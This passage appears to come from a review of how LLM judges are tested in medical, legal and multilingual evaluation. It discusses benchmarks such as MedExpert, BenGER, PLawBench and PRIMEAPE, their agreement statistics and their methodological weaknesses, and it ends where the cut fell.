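The more reliable of the two tests used MedExpert, which has 540 chatbot replies to questions about prenatal care and young adults' mental health. Clinicians had marked what each reply left out and rated the harm from mild to life-threatening. The researchers counted a reply as incomplete if any omission was rated worse than mild, and 34% of replies were incomplete. They measured the judges by AUC, the probability that a judge rates a random complete reply above a random incomplete one. Guessing gives 0.5, and the judges scored between 0.49 and 0.56. With a checklist,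 GPT-5 Mini flagged nearly every reply, including all the incomplete ones.

The second test used 1,281 HealthBench conversations, and the judges did slightly better there, with AUCs up to 0.66. However, its "clinician" verdicts came from GPT-4.1, which checked sample answers against criteria written by physicians, so the test partly compares LLMs with each other. In both tests, clinicians would still have had to read at least 90% of all replies to catch 90% of the incomplete ones, so no judge could usefully reduce their work.

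Adding examples to the prompt mostly made the judges stricter. When Llama rated the HealthBench conversations on a five-point scale, examples raised its recall, the share of incomplete replies it caught, from 27% to 68%, but its AUC went from 0.65 to 0.64. It flagged more replies without getting better at telling which ones were incomplete, so recall alone would have wrongly suggested that it had improved.

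Even when a clinician and a judge both rated a reply incomplete, their reasons also had to be compared, and these matched fully in 24.6% of cases, partly in 45.2% and not at all in 30.2%. In one case, the reply was about lifting weights during pregnancy. The clinician's reason was that it lacked a warning about weights that could fall on the abdomen, while the judge's was that it lacked advice on when to stop exercising and didn't mention conditions such as pre-eclampsia.

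These percentages are rough, because GPT-5 Mini did the matching and was also one of the judges. Two clinicians might often name different omissions too, so judging whether 24.6% is low requires a human baseline. The models were also not the strongest available in 2026. Still, the mismatch matters if a system uses the judge's criticism to rewrite a reply, because the system could add a paragraph on pre-eclampsia and leave out the warning the clinician wanted.

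### Short answers and the option to abstain

Judges do much better when the correct answer is short and known. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026) built MedQADE from 3,800 fill-in-the-blank questions on flashcards that German medical students use. Five LLMs answered each question with a word or short term. Physicians and nine LLM judges, who could see the flashcard's answer, then marked the LLMs' answers correct or incorrect, or abstained.

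Ten physicians each marked the same 200 questions, and the average kappa between two of them was 0.612. The judges were compared with the physicians' majority verdict, so for a fair comparison Philipp and colleagues also compared each physician with the majority of the other nine, which gave an average kappa of 0.709. The best judge, Gemini 3 Flash, came close to that at 0.694, while GPT-5.4 Mini reached 0.616 and the weakest judge, Gemma 3 4B, only 0.327.

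A reference answer can also mislead a judge. Lasik, Pokrywka and colleagues (2026), in *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams*, had DeepSeek-V4-Pro grade 743 open answers that medical experts had also graded. The model accepted 270 and the experts 220, and agreement between them was 0.649 by kappa. A senior physician reviewed 74 disagreements and found that LLM judges relied too much on overlap with the reference answer. The judges could miss an error in the rest of the answer, or a medical term that doesn't exist. Some of the disagreements came from poor Polish, but a judge could overlook an error outside the matching text in any language. When grading a reply to a patient, it might approve one that names the right drug but adds dangerous advice.

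The physicians in the German study abstained more often as questions got harder, with the typical rate rising from 2.7% on the easiest questions to 13.7% on the hardest. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini, the two best judges, never abstained in 19,000 verdicts, so a hospital that relied on their abstentions to flag answers for review would not have sent any to a physician. Five other judges abstained at most 0.51% of the time. The two smallest models abstained more, but not consistently more on hard questions. The instructions may explain part of this, since they described the models as medical experts and allowed them to abstain only if they lacked the expertise.

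Philipp and colleagues also report that four of five judges rated their own answers 8 to 16 percentage points more favourably than judges from other model families did. The judges rated the same answers, but the comparison doesn't adjust for each judge's general leniency, so a judge that rates all answers leniently would show the same pattern. Buckley and colleagues found no systematic self-preference among three leading models on four GRAND-ROUNDS tasks. Choosing a judge from a different family than the chatbot it grades is still sensible.

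### What a medical judge benchmark should contain

A benchmark for medical judges should have physician labels for each criterion, because a judge that can check facts may be poor at assessing safety or treatment. Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Consilium*, cite a comparison of five judges in which even the best reproduced clinicians' ratings on only some of 11 criteria. For their benchmark of second opinions, they adjusted the judge's instructions separately for each criterion. To keep a good average from hiding a serious error, they give a report containing an invented, clinically important fact 0 out of 3 for factual accuracy, and any conclusion based on that fact can get at most 1.

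The benchmark also needs enough unsafe answers, each labeled by how much harm it could do. A judge must catch all of 59 independent examples to show with 95% confidence that it misses no more than 5% of dangerous answers. The test needs 93 examples if the judge misses one, and 124 if it misses two. Each kind of danger that the benchmark reports separately, such as wrong doses or missed emergencies, needs this many examples. Random sampling would rarely supply that many, so physicians would have to look for failures or provoke them, as they did for part of HealthBench Professional.

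Finally, the judge must be able to defer to a physician, and the benchmark must test whether it defers on the answers it would misjudge. Suppose a judge is wrong on 150 of 1,000 answers and defers on 200. If those 200 include 90 of the errors, its error rate on the rest falls from 15% to 7.5%. If it defers at random, its error rate on the rest stays at about 15%, and the physicians' work achieves little. Philipp and colleagues recommend reporting the error rate alongside the share of answers the judge decides itself.

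A simple filter is unlikely to identify the items that divide physicians. Borgohain and Mariathas tried to predict them in HealthBench from features such as length and wording, and reached an AUC of only 0.58. The benchmark should therefore include answers on which physicians split or abstained, and keep their individual verdicts, so that researchers can check whether the judge also defers on them.

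## Testing judges of legal work

Legal graders disagree widely, even about students' exam answers. In a 2024 German study, Clemens Hufeld had 23 graders mark 15 beginners' law exams on a scale from 0 to 18, where 4 is a pass. Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues (2026) report in *BenGER* that the lowest and highest grades for the same answer were 6.47 points apart on average, which is more than the difference between a failing 3 and a comfortable pass at 9. Only 42% of grades were within a point of the answer's mean grade.

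Legal work is hard to judge partly because two sound arguments can reach opposite results. An answer that departs from the reference solution may be wrong, or it may be a defensible reading of the law that the solution's author rejected. Nagl and colleagues tell their judge to give comparable marks to a well-argued alternative. *AppellateGen* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has LLMs draft appeal judgments for real Chinese cases and gives a draft no points for its verdict if the court decided the other way. That makes sense for a system meant to predict what courts will do, but it penalizes good arguments that the court rejected.

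Graders mark the reasoning as well as the conclusion. *PLAWBENCH* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an answer about a divorced couple who still lived together and were disputing lottery winnings. Without a rubric, a judge gave the answer 76.5 of 80 points. With a rubric written for that case, the answer scored 49 overall, earning all 10 points for its conclusion but only 5 of 20 for the statutes it cited.

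Legal labels also apply only in one jurisdiction and only until the law changes. Nagl and colleagues warn against using their rubric outside German law. Yang and colleagues collected only court judgments from 2021 onwards, because China's Civil Code took effect that year and older judgments rest on different statutes.

### BenGER

BenGER (Benchmark for German Law) contains 596 exam cases and 531 short questions on legal principles. Its main purpose is to rank 12 LLM systems, with GPT-5.4 Mini as the judge. For each issue in the case, a German exam solution has to name the relevant rule, explain what the rule requires, apply it to the facts and draw a conclusion.

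The judge receives the case, a reference solution and the answer, and scores the answer on ten criteria that add up to 100 points. The correct result is worth 20 points. Legal knowledge and the application of the law to the facts are worth 15 each. Spotting the issues, choosing the right legal basis, concentrating on the central problems and following the expected method are worth 10 each. Structure is worth 5, language 3 and formalities 2. An answer needs 50 points to pass.

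To check the judge, the team took three solutions to each of 15 newly written cases. One person wrote a solution using ordinary legal research, another wrote one with help from LLMs, and an LLM wrote the third alone. Three reviewers from a group of five marked each solution with the judge's rubric, without knowing how it had been produced. Nagl and colleagues put the reviewers at about the level of students taking the first state examination, so they had legal training but were not senior lawyers.

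The paper's main figures are for GPT-5.4 Mini on the 30 solutions written by people, half of whom had help from LLMs. Its marks had a correlation of 0.76 with the reviewers' average mark, and its kappa on whether a solution passes was 0.60. On the 15 solutions that LLMs wrote alone, the correlation was 0.64 and kappa was 0.40. The drop could be due to chance, because with so few solutions the 95% confidence intervals for the two correlations are wide, at roughly 0.55 to 0.88 and 0.19 to 0.87.

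Disagreement among the reviewers doesn't explain the drop. Their intraclass correlation, which is 1 when reviewers give identical marks, was 0.69 on the LLM-written solutions and 0.71 on those by unaided people, so they agreed about equally well on both. Given the 0.69, a fourth reviewer's marks should have a correlation of about 0.77 with the average of the other three, compared with the judge's 0.64.

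Nagl and colleagues conclude that the judge's marks fall within the range of human disagreement, but that range is very wide. The highest and lowest of the three reviewers' marks for a solution were 5.2 grade points apart on average. The paper treats this as similar to Hufeld's 6.47, although 23 graders will almost always produce a wider range than three. If grades follow a bell curve, the standard deviation is about 1.7 grade points for Hufeld's graders and about 3.1 for BenGER's reviewers. BenGER's reviewers therefore seem to have disagreed considerably more, which makes it easier for a judge's marks to fall within their range.

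### Why answers written by LLMs matter most

BenGER ranks only LLMs, and a law firm would mostly use a judge to check an LLM's drafts. A judge's results on human-written solutions are weak evidence of how well it would do in either role, because LLMs make different mistakes from people. In BenGER, the leading LLMs often wrote long solutions that treated the central problem superficially, while weaker ones wrote well-organised solutions based on the wrong legal rule. A judge that gives too much weight to form could score both kinds too highly.

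The team tested six judges with the alt-test, which checks whether a judge is a reasonable substitute for a reviewer, and set the margin at 0.15. The test leaves out one reviewer at a time, and a judge had to win against at least three of the five to pass. The table also shows how often the judge's mark was at least as close to the other reviewers' marks as the left-out reviewer's was, a figure calculated from the results for each reviewer. The last two columns show how many points out of 100 the judge's marks were above or below the reviewers' average.

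| Judge | Wins, human-written | Wins, LLM-written | At least as close, human-written | At least as close, LLM-written | Average difference, human-written | Average difference, LLM-written |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 61% | 40% | 0.0 | −0.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 54% | 64% | −2.1 | +1.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 58% | 47% | +0.6 | +6.9 |
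| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 57% | 27% | +6.8 | +18.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 56% | 47% | +2.1 | +5.8 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 40% | 29% | +8.7 | +16.7 |

GPT-5.4 Mini and Opus passed on the human-written solutions, and no judge passed on the LLM-written ones. Both results are uncertain because each reviewer had marked only 13 to 21 of the human-written solutions that a judge also scored, and 7 to 11 of the LLM-written ones. Calderon and colleagues recommend 50 to 100. When Nagl and colleagues resampled the solutions, no judge passed consistently.

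The samples of LLM-written solutions were so small that even a good judge would probably have failed. Opus was closer to the other reviewers than one reviewer was on seven of nine solutions, and this still didn't count as a win. Nagl and colleagues treat the fall in win rate as a broad pattern because it affected all the judges that had passed or come close. Opus's fall is probably due to the smaller sample, though, since it compared better with the reviewers on LLM-written solutions (64%) than on human-written ones (54%). GPT-5.4 Mini's result is more worrying because its figure fell from 61% to 40%, and against one reviewer it was as close to the others on only 1 of 11 solutions.

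GPT-5.4 Mini's average difference of almost zero is also misleading, because large errors in both directions cancelled out. The standard deviation of its differences on LLM-written solutions was 16 points. It may avoid giving very low marks, since it gave Llama 4's 15 solutions an average of 38 points, while reviewers gave two of them an average of 20.

Gemini's marks for the LLM-written solutions were far too high, but the differences had a standard deviation of only 8 points. If that held in a larger sample, subtracting 18 points from Gemini's marks would make them more accurate than GPT-5.4 Mini's for individual LLM-written solutions. The same correction would be much too large for human-written solutions, so a team would need to know whether a human or an LLM wrote each one.

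The human reviews cover only the 15 new cases, so they don't show how well the judge marks the other 581 exam cases, which come from a law journal, or the short questions, which use a different rubric.

### Weaker checks against people

PLawBench contains 850 questions about Chinese legal practice, grouped by task into analysing a case, drafting a court document and advising a member of the public. To choose their judge, Shi and colleagues ran a pilot study in which three legal experts graded each response to a sample of at least 10% of the questions from each legal field. The team then calculated the correlation between the experts' scores and those of three candidate judges.

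| Judge | Case analysis | Drafting | Advice to the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.814 | 0.710 | 0.469 |
| Qwen3-Max | 0.614 | 0.749 | 0.847 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.809 | 0.715 | 0.861 |

Shi and colleagues chose Gemini, which is reasonable because it wasn't weak on any kind of work. The pilot also shows the danger of testing a judge on only one kind of legal work. Someone who looked only at case analysis would have picked GPT-5.1, the worst of the three on advice. However, the whole benchmark has just 60 advice questions and 40 drafting questions. If the team sampled close to its 10% minimum, the results for advice and drafting rest on about six and four questions. A correlation also can't show whether a judge is too lenient, and BenGER's results suggest that Gemini 3.1 Pro, a related model, may be.

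After choosing DeepSeek-V3.2 as their judge, Yang and colleagues checked it against four legal experts' reviews of 50 randomly chosen drafts of appeal judgments. Kappa between the judge and the experts was 0.452 on whether the appeal should succeed. Yang and colleagues call this substantial, but it would be moderate on most scales. The rank correlations were 0.770 for the verdict, 0.710 for the logic, 0.630 for the use of statutes and 0.453 for the facts. The low figure for facts matters because appeal courts in China can hear new evidence, and the judge is supposed to check whether a draft takes it into account. Without a figure for how well the experts agreed with one another on these drafts, it is impossible to tell how much of the gap is due to the judge's errors.

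DeepSeek-V3.2 had also written the first version of the dataset's annotations, including the new facts and the reasons for reversing a decision. Experts reviewed only the roughly 5% of cases that the model marked as low-confidence. If the model misread a judgment without marking the case as low-confidence, the error could enter the dataset, and the same model might later give a draft a higher score for repeating it.

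*BRIEFME* (Woo, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, 2025) had the weakest human check. The benchmark uses briefs (the written arguments that lawyers submit to a court) from US Supreme Court cases. LLMs write a heading for a section or fill in a missing one, and OpenAI's o3-mini scores the headings from 1 to 5. The team also recruited legal experts to score some headings, but the experts agreed poorly. Some gave generic or irrelevant reasons, and the team suspected them of using AI tools.

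One qualified author, rather than newly recruited experts, rated how fair each score and its justification were. The author gave o3-mini's scores an average of 4.6 out of 5 for section headings and 4.9 for missing headings, while the averages for individual experts ranged from 2.4 to 4.3. Woo and colleagues conclude that the judge is more reliable than the experts. They had sensibly shuffled and paraphrased the justifications so that the author wouldn't recognise the source. But finding a verdict fair after reading a reason for it is much easier than reaching the same verdict independently. The MT-Bench voters also found most of GPT-4's verdicts reasonable when these differed from their own. It would have been better for the author, and preferably two outside lawyers, to score the headings before seeing any other scores.

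The weak check matters because Woo and colleagues use the judge to support the claim that GPT-4o writes better headings than Supreme Court lawyers. On section headings, the judge, o3-mini, gave GPT-4o an average of 4.3 and the lawyers 4.0. It had already removed about 43% of the lawyers' headings from the dataset for scoring 3 or less, which favoured the lawyers. But when the author reviewed 105 headings by LLMs, it was hard to tell whether those scored 5 were better than those scored 4. The judge could separate good headings from bad ones, but a difference of 0.3 near the top of the scale may reflect only the judge's preferences.

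### When judges agree only with one another

Some benchmarks compare LLM judges only with one another. *Magis-Bench* (Pires, Bonás and colleagues, 2026) uses 74 questions from Brazilian exams for aspiring court judges. Four LLM judges, and no humans, scored answers by 23 LLMs against the official marking criteria. The LLM judges' rankings agreed almost perfectly, with a Kendall's W of 0.984 (0 means no agreement and 1 means identical rankings).

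Such close agreement is less impressive than it looks. The LLMs' average scores ranged from 1.82 to 6.97 out of 10, so most were easy to rank. Each average covers all 74 questions, so errors on single answers can cancel out. Rankings also don't reflect leniency, and one judge, Gemini 3 Pro, gave 19 of the 23 LLMs the highest score of the four judges. Two of the judges came from Google, so they may score in similar ways.

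Pires and colleagues also tested whether the judges could recognise an excellent answer. They gave GPT-5.2 the marking criteria and had it answer the questions, and the judges gave its answers an average score of 9.957. This shows that a judge can find the expected points when an answer contains them. But judges that give full marks to any text that repeats the criteria, however poor the legal argument, could also produce this score. Pires and colleagues acknowledge that agreement does not guarantee correctness and that their judges may reward formality or miss subtle legal errors. They recommend a human check as the next step.

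BenGER, which includes human marks, shows that LLM judges can agree with each other and still be wrong. Five of its judges ranked the 12 systems in nearly the same order as the sixth, GPT-5.4 Mini, with rank correlations of 0.92 to 0.97. But the share of solutions that passed ranged from 58% with Opus as the judge to 88% with Qwen3.5. Gemini and Qwen3.5 come from different companies, and their average marks for each of the five best systems were within six points of each other. Comparing only these two judges would not have revealed that both marked LLM-written solutions about 17 or 18 points higher than the human reviewers did.

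Averaging the judges' scores wouldn't have solved the problem. Based on the figures in the table, a panel of all six would have marked LLM-written solutions about 8 points too high and human-written ones about 3 points too high, giving LLMs an unfair advantage of about 5 points over people.

Averaging the scores of a panel of judges reduces errors that its members don't share. If k judges make equally large random errors, and r is the correlation between the errors of any two judges, averaging multiplies the size of the error by √((1 + (k − 1) × r) / k). Three judges reduce it by 42% if their errors are unrelated, but by only 18% if the correlation is 0.5. At that correlation, no panel, however large, can reduce it by more than 29%. Averaging doesn't reduce an error that every judge makes, such as accepting an invented case.

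Studies with human marks suggest that panels of LLM judges are still worth using. *GPBAM* (Zubaer, Wendlinger and colleagues, 2026) cites GradeLegal, which compared 27 LLMs with examiners' marks on German law exams. Combining several LLMs matched the examiners better than any single LLM did, by up to 0.15 in weighted kappa. Agreement was far higher on public law than on criminal law, so a panel that works in one field of law needs a new test in another. LEXam, a benchmark built from 340 Swiss law exams with 2,841 open questions, also uses a panel, and its builders compared the panel with human experts, a step worth copying in other benchmarks.

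GPBAM contains 81 German public-law cases with reference solutions that average 7,080 words. Three open-weight LLMs score each answer, and the median counts, so one extreme score can't decide the result. As controls, Zubaer and colleagues submitted the reference solutions, which scored 100, and solutions to the wrong case and copies of the facts, which scored 0. These controls can expose a useless judge, but passing them doesn't show that a judge can tell a 45 from a 55, the range where students pass or fail a German exam.

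### What these benchmarks leave out

Most of the evidence comes from exams, which state all the facts and usually come with a reference solution. In daily work, a lawyer who asks an LLM for a memo has no reference solution to give the judge. BriefMe uses real briefs and also tests whether a system can find the right case to cite, but its LLM judge scores only headings. PLawBench includes drafting, but only of documents for court. None of these benchmarks tests a judge on contracts or on the memos that lawyers write for colleagues.

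Invented citations are a more serious gap. Zubaer and colleagues cite a test in which three commercial legal research tools made false or unsupported statements in 17% to 33% of answers. Shi and colleagues found that several leading LLMs cited repealed laws, or gave the right article number with the wrong content. A judge that sees only text can't look up a case, and BenGER's prompt forbids outside sources. Yang and colleagues' rubric gives almost no points for citing a statute that doesn't exist, but their correlation of 0.630 for the use of statutes doesn't show how many invented ones the judge caught.

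A program should therefore look up every citation in a legal database before the judge reads the draft. The judge still has to decide whether a real case supports the argument. To test this, lawyers could take sound memos and replace some citations with invented cases, repealed statutes, and real cases that decided a different point. They should report the judge's recall separately for each type of error, because a judge with a database may catch every invented case and still accept most of the irrelevant ones.

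Judges have had very little testing on advice to ordinary clients. PLawBench's 60 questions are a good start because they imitate how people describe their problems. Clients leave out facts that hurt their case, or say that someone "defrauded" them when no fraud in the legal sense took place. A good reply asks for the missing facts, so the rubric lists the questions a reply should ask. A judge that rewards complete and confident answers would prefer the wrong reply, which may be why GPT-5.1 did so much worse on these questions than on case analysis. However, the set is entirely Chinese, and its experts graded replies for legal quality, so it doesn't test whether a judge would notice that a client is likely to misunderstand the advice or miss a deadline because of it.

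## Testing judges in languages other than English

A strong LLM judge will return verdicts in dozens of languages, but a developer who can't read those languages can't easily tell when the verdicts are poor. Studies test these judges in three ways. Some check whether a judge gives the same verdict when the same answer appears in another language. Others compare its verdicts with those of native speakers. A few check whether it detects details a local reader would find wrong, such as a coffee shop in a story set in Bangladesh, where readers would expect a roadside tea stall. A judge can do well on one of these tests and badly on the others.

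### The same answer in different languages

Fu and Liu (2025), in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, gave five LLM judges the same answers in several languages. The answers covered 25 languages and five tasks, including reading questions, maths problems and summaries. The judges either marked each answer correct or incorrect, or graded it from 1 to 5. If a judge's verdicts depend only on content, they should be the same in every language.

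The measure was Fleiss' kappa, which extends Cohen's kappa to more than two raters, with each language treated as a rater. Observed agreement is the share of language pairs that received the same verdict, averaged over the answers. Chance agreement is the sum of each verdict's squared share.

Fu and Liu report a low average kappa of about 0.3, but their individual results average even lower, at 0.24 for correct-or-incorrect verdicts and 0.17 for grades. However, every answer in the test was a correct reference answer, so a good judge would accept nearly all of them, and kappa can be very low when one label is rare. The agreement rates for three of the results, calculated from the published kappas, show how much this affects kappa.

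| Judge and task | Correct answers accepted | Same verdict in two languages | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, reading questions | 98% | 96% | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o, summaries | 66% | 79% | 0.54 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, maths | 64% | 59% | 0.10 |

GPT-4o has the highest kappa in the study, at 0.54, but GPT-3.5 gave the same verdict in two languages far more often, despite a kappa of 0.14. Llama's kappa of 0.10 does reflect a serious problem, since its verdict on a maths answer changed with the language about 41% of the time. The average kappa of 0.3 therefore mixes real inconsistency with an artefact of the test.

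Some differences between languages are large enough to matter. On reading questions, agreement (kappa) between the judges' verdicts in English and their verdicts in Spanish or German was 0.30 to 0.61. On maths in Telugu, agreement with the English verdicts fell as low as 0.002. Aya Expanse, which was trained specifically for multilingual use, was not clearly more consistent than the general models, and larger models were not reliably more consistent than smaller ones.

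Consistency is also weak evidence that a judge is right. In this test, a judge that accepted every answer would be perfectly consistent and 100% accurate, because there were no wrong answers. Fu and Lu (2026) fixed this in *When Languages Disagree* by pairing each question with its correct answer or a wrong one, with equal probability. GPT-4.1 judged 95% of the answers correctly on a story-completion task and 83% on a task about causes and effects.

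They report kappas of only 0.29 and 0.18 for these two results, but the first can't measure agreement between the verdicts themselves if each item had the same answer in every language. A judge that is right 95% of the time must give the same verdict in two languages at least 89% of the time, and with half of the judged answers wrong, that means a kappa of at least 0.78. The figures may measure agreement on whether the judge was right, in which case they would again be low because errors are rare.

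Their main experiment gives clearer evidence that a judge can become more consistent without becoming more accurate. The judge translates an item into several languages and judges each version separately. It then receives its own conflicting verdicts, with the reasons for each, and judges again. With a small Qwen model, three rounds of this raised accuracy on the causes-and-effects task from 58.6% to 63.4%. After the third round, accuracy fell while consistency kept rising. A majority vote across languages was 49% accurate, which is about chance and worse than not translating at all.

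### Agreement with native speakers

Researchers need verdicts from fluent speakers to check whether a judge is right about tone or overall quality. Mikhailov and colleagues collected such verdicts for PRIMEAPE in English, French, Spanish, Urdu, Hindi, Norwegian and Yoruba. An annotator compared each of 2,205 pairs of answers on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality, choosing the better answer or declaring a tie. The team then tested twelve LLM judges.

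The table shows how often people declared ties and the macro-F1 scores of two of the best judges. Macro-F1 here is F1 averaged over the three possible verdicts, then over the five criteria.

| Language | Comparisons | Ties on naturalness | Ties on truthfulness | Ties on overall quality | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1,242 | 46.5% | 85.7% | 13.8% | 42.5 | 41.5 |
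| French | 103 | 95.1% | 89.3% | 4.9% | 41.6 | 39.5 |
| Spanish | 86 | 12.8% | 98.8% | 5.8% | 48.1 | 46.9 |
| Norwegian | 174 | 24.7% | 69.0% | 10.9% | 44.4 | 43.6 |
| Hindi | 200 | 2.5% | 46.0% | 2.0% | 65.5 | 64.8 |
| Urdu | 200 | 41.0% | 43.5% | 33.5% | 54.2 | 54.8 |
| Yoruba | 200 | 15.5% | 28.0% | 16.5% | 49.7 | 34.3 |

Gemini's higher score in Yoruba than in English is more likely to reflect differences in how annotators used ties than better judging in Yoruba. French annotators called 95% of pairs equally natural and Hindi annotators 2.5%, although the prompts were translations of the same 20 English instructions. The project had 15 annotators in total for seven languages, so a few people's habits could decide a language's results. The models that wrote the answers also differed between English and the other languages. Mikhailov and colleagues warn against attributing the differences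 to language alone.

Comparing two judges within a language is safer than comparing scores across languages, since both judge the same answers and are scored against the same labels. Gemini and Qwen3-32B score within about two points of each other in six languages but 15 points apart in Yoruba. A developer who knows no Yoruba can still notice when a judge fails to give a usable verdict, which happened in that language about a quarter of the time with Qwen3-32B and 87% of the time with Llama 3.1 8B.

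Averages over the five criteria hide other failures. Gemini scored 58.5 on relevance but only 40.2 on naturalness, the criterion where being a native speaker probably matters most. The judges also declared far fewer ties than people did. On safety, people saw no difference in 95% of pairs. Three judges, GPT-4o mini and two Llama models, agreed with people on Yoruba safety 6% of the time because they nearly always picked a winner. Always guessing the most common label for each language and criterion would give 66% agreement, and only Gemini did better, at 69%.

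One annotator labeled each comparison and a second person reviewed the label, so there is no human baseline. If two Norwegian speakers would often disagree about which answer sounds more natural, a score of 44 might be close to the best a judge could get. The results also depend on the wording of the judge's instructions. Mikhailov and colleagues tried three prompts, and the same judge came first under all three in only 4 of the 35 combinations of language and criterion.

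### Explanations and panels

PRIMEAPE shows that judges can give coherent explanations for verdicts that people reject, so a developer who can't read Urdu has good reason not to rely on a judge's explanation of its verdict. Annotators in English, Norwegian and Urdu read judges' explanations without seeing the answers and said which answer each explanation favoured. When the judge's verdict contradicted the human label, 87% of the explanations clearly supported the judge's verdict and 2% supported the human label.

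Asking for explanations didn't reliably improve the verdicts either. When judges assessed all five criteria at once, explanations raised macro-F1 by 1.4 points on average, but much of that gain came from three weak judges that gave usable verdicts more often. Six of the other nine did worse. When judges assessed each criterion separately, explanations lowered the average by 1.5 points. Fu and Liu had found that explanations made GPT-4o's grades more consistent across languages, raising kappa on reading questions from 0.25 to 0.32. The two results are compatible because a judge can become more consistent without agreeing more closely with human judgments.

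Panels of judges did no better than Gemini alone, which scored 49.4. A majority vote of the five best judges scored 48.9, and a vote of all twelve scored 45.7. Voting did not help because the judges shared too many errors. They agreed with one another (kappa 0.46) more than with people (0.28). In 9% of verdicts, all five of the best judges agreed with one another but not with the annotator. In more than half of those cases, the judges preferred one answer and the annotator saw a tie.

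Fu and Liu recommend panels, but they compared a panel of three open models with the least consistent of the three. The panel had a higher kappa than the most consistent model in only two of ten tests. A panel helps protect against choosing the worst judge for a language, but labelling some examples to find the best judge will usually be more useful.

### Cultural errors

Fluent text with correct facts can still seem wrong to a local reader. *JuICE* (2026), a benchmark of such errors, gives the example of a story set in Indonesia that mentions jasmine as a pleasant city smell. Many Indonesian readers would associate jasmine with funerals and ceremonies.

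The benchmark contains 1,050 LLM responses to requests for stories, ideas and everyday advice about the United States, South Korea, Indonesia and Bangladesh. The responses are in English and, for the three Asian countries, also in the main local language. Two people from the relevant country and two LLMs, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, marked the errors in each response. The benchmark includes only the errors that every person who checked them agreed on, which left 7,470 errors of language, logic and culture.

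Cultural errors occur in English as well as in local languages. The Korean responses contain 1,107 errors and the English responses about Korea contain 1,009, so a company that uses a judge only in English still has to consider readers in other countries.

Judges had to mark the passages that contained errors. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, with an F1 of 0.51. It found 55% of the errors, and 46% of the passages it marked were real errors. GPT-5.5 scored 0.50 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.44. In a simpler test, judges only said whether a given sentence contained an error. Claude was right 85% of the time but caught 24% of the faulty sentences. By the same figures, a judge that never flagged anything would have been right about 82% of the time.

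The overall scores may favour judges related to the two LLMs that helped find the errors. Local readers found about 2.3 errors per response and the final set has about 7.1, so most of the errors seem to have come from the LLMs, with people confirming them afterwards. The two judges with the highest F1 are later versions of those LLMs. On the errors that local readers had found themselves, the best recall was 48%, so every judge missed more than half of them. The researchers also report an F1 of at most 0.26 on this subset, but that figure is too low if it counts the other confirmed errors as false alarms, so recall is the better guide.

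The judges were best at finding language mistakes and false facts. Among the six strongest judges, recall on false facts about a culture ranged from 38% to 69%. Recall on missing cultural context, such as advice that leaves out something any local would mention, ranged from 19% to 31%. Fact-checking doesn't solve the problem. One response said that Korean bakeries sometimes use black garlic in chocolate truffles, and an automatic check accepted this because sweet garlic bread is common in Korea. Korean annotators rejected the claim, saying that this doesn't exist there.

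Giving Gemma 4 31B definitions and examples of each kind of error raised its recall from 34% to 39% but lowered its precision from 60% to 52%. When the examples covered only language mistakes and false facts, its recall fell on most of the subtler kinds of error. A definition of "connotation" doesn't supply missing cultural knowledge, such as what jasmine means to Indonesians.

The annotators came mainly from universities, and older or less educated readers might object to different things. The responses also vary in difficulty between countries, so the scores don't show which culture a judge understands best.

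### Translating a test or building a new one

Translating an English benchmark is usually the cheapest way to get a multilingual one. *M-RewardBench* (2024) covers 23 languages this way, with 2,869 pairs in each. Translation keeps the content and labels the same, so if a judge does worse in another language, the drop isn't due to the choice of questions. But *M-RewardBench* found that reward models scored higher where the translations were better, so some of the gap between English and other languages may come from the translations.

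Translation can also make a label false. One MT-Bench prompt requires every sentence to start with A, and a correct English answer would stop being correct when translated into Hindi. Translated prompts also reflect what English speakers ask about. A fully translated set is unlikely to contain the mistakes LLMs make when writing in the target language. It would also not have revealed the failure that Raju and colleagues noticed, in which a judge preferred replies in the wrong language.

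PRIMEAPE avoids some translation problems by translating only the prompts. LLMs then write new answers in each language, and people label them. The prompts stay comparable, but the answers differ across languages, so the set can't test whether a judge gives the same answer the same verdict in every language.

MM-Eval combines human preferences with automatically labelled comparisons in 18 languages. It has 4,981 pairs, or about 277 per language. Automatic labels make it easier to add languages, but they work best where a program can check the answer, so results on the two kinds of label should be reported separately. According to *JuICE*'s review of earlier work, MM-Eval found that judges often default to middling scores in languages with little training data. An average score could hide this, because a judge that gives everything a 3 out of 5 is never far from the correct score.

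MENLO has only human labels and covers 47 language varieties. It is the best of these three for testing whether a judge can tell if text sounds right to its readers, but it has the fewest pairs per language, about 137 on average out of 6,423. For a judge that agrees with people 80% of the time, that gives a margin of error of about 7 points in each variety. This is precise enough to identify a judge that fails badly in a language, but not to choose between two good ones.

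*BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) uses no human labels. It damages a good answer, for instance by dropping sentences, changing numbers or repeating text, and the judge should prefer the original. A small Qwen model preferred the original 84% of the time in Hindi, 82% in English, 77% in Arabic and 66% in Swahili. In Swahili, it gave the same verdict only 48% of the time when the order of the two answers was swapped.

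The Swahili result is worrying, but the test used just ten original answers per language. KC describes a 23-point gap between Hindi and Swahili on a combined reliability score, but the scores of 0.714 and 0.550 are 16 points apart. The damage may also differ across languages, because one method removes capitalised words and others that look like names, and neither Hindi nor Arabic has capital letters. The approach is best as a quick screen for judges that can't tell a damaged answer from the original, since they aren't ready for a test with native speakers. Judges that pass may still miss an unnatural phrase or a subtle mistake.

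### What researchers usually check

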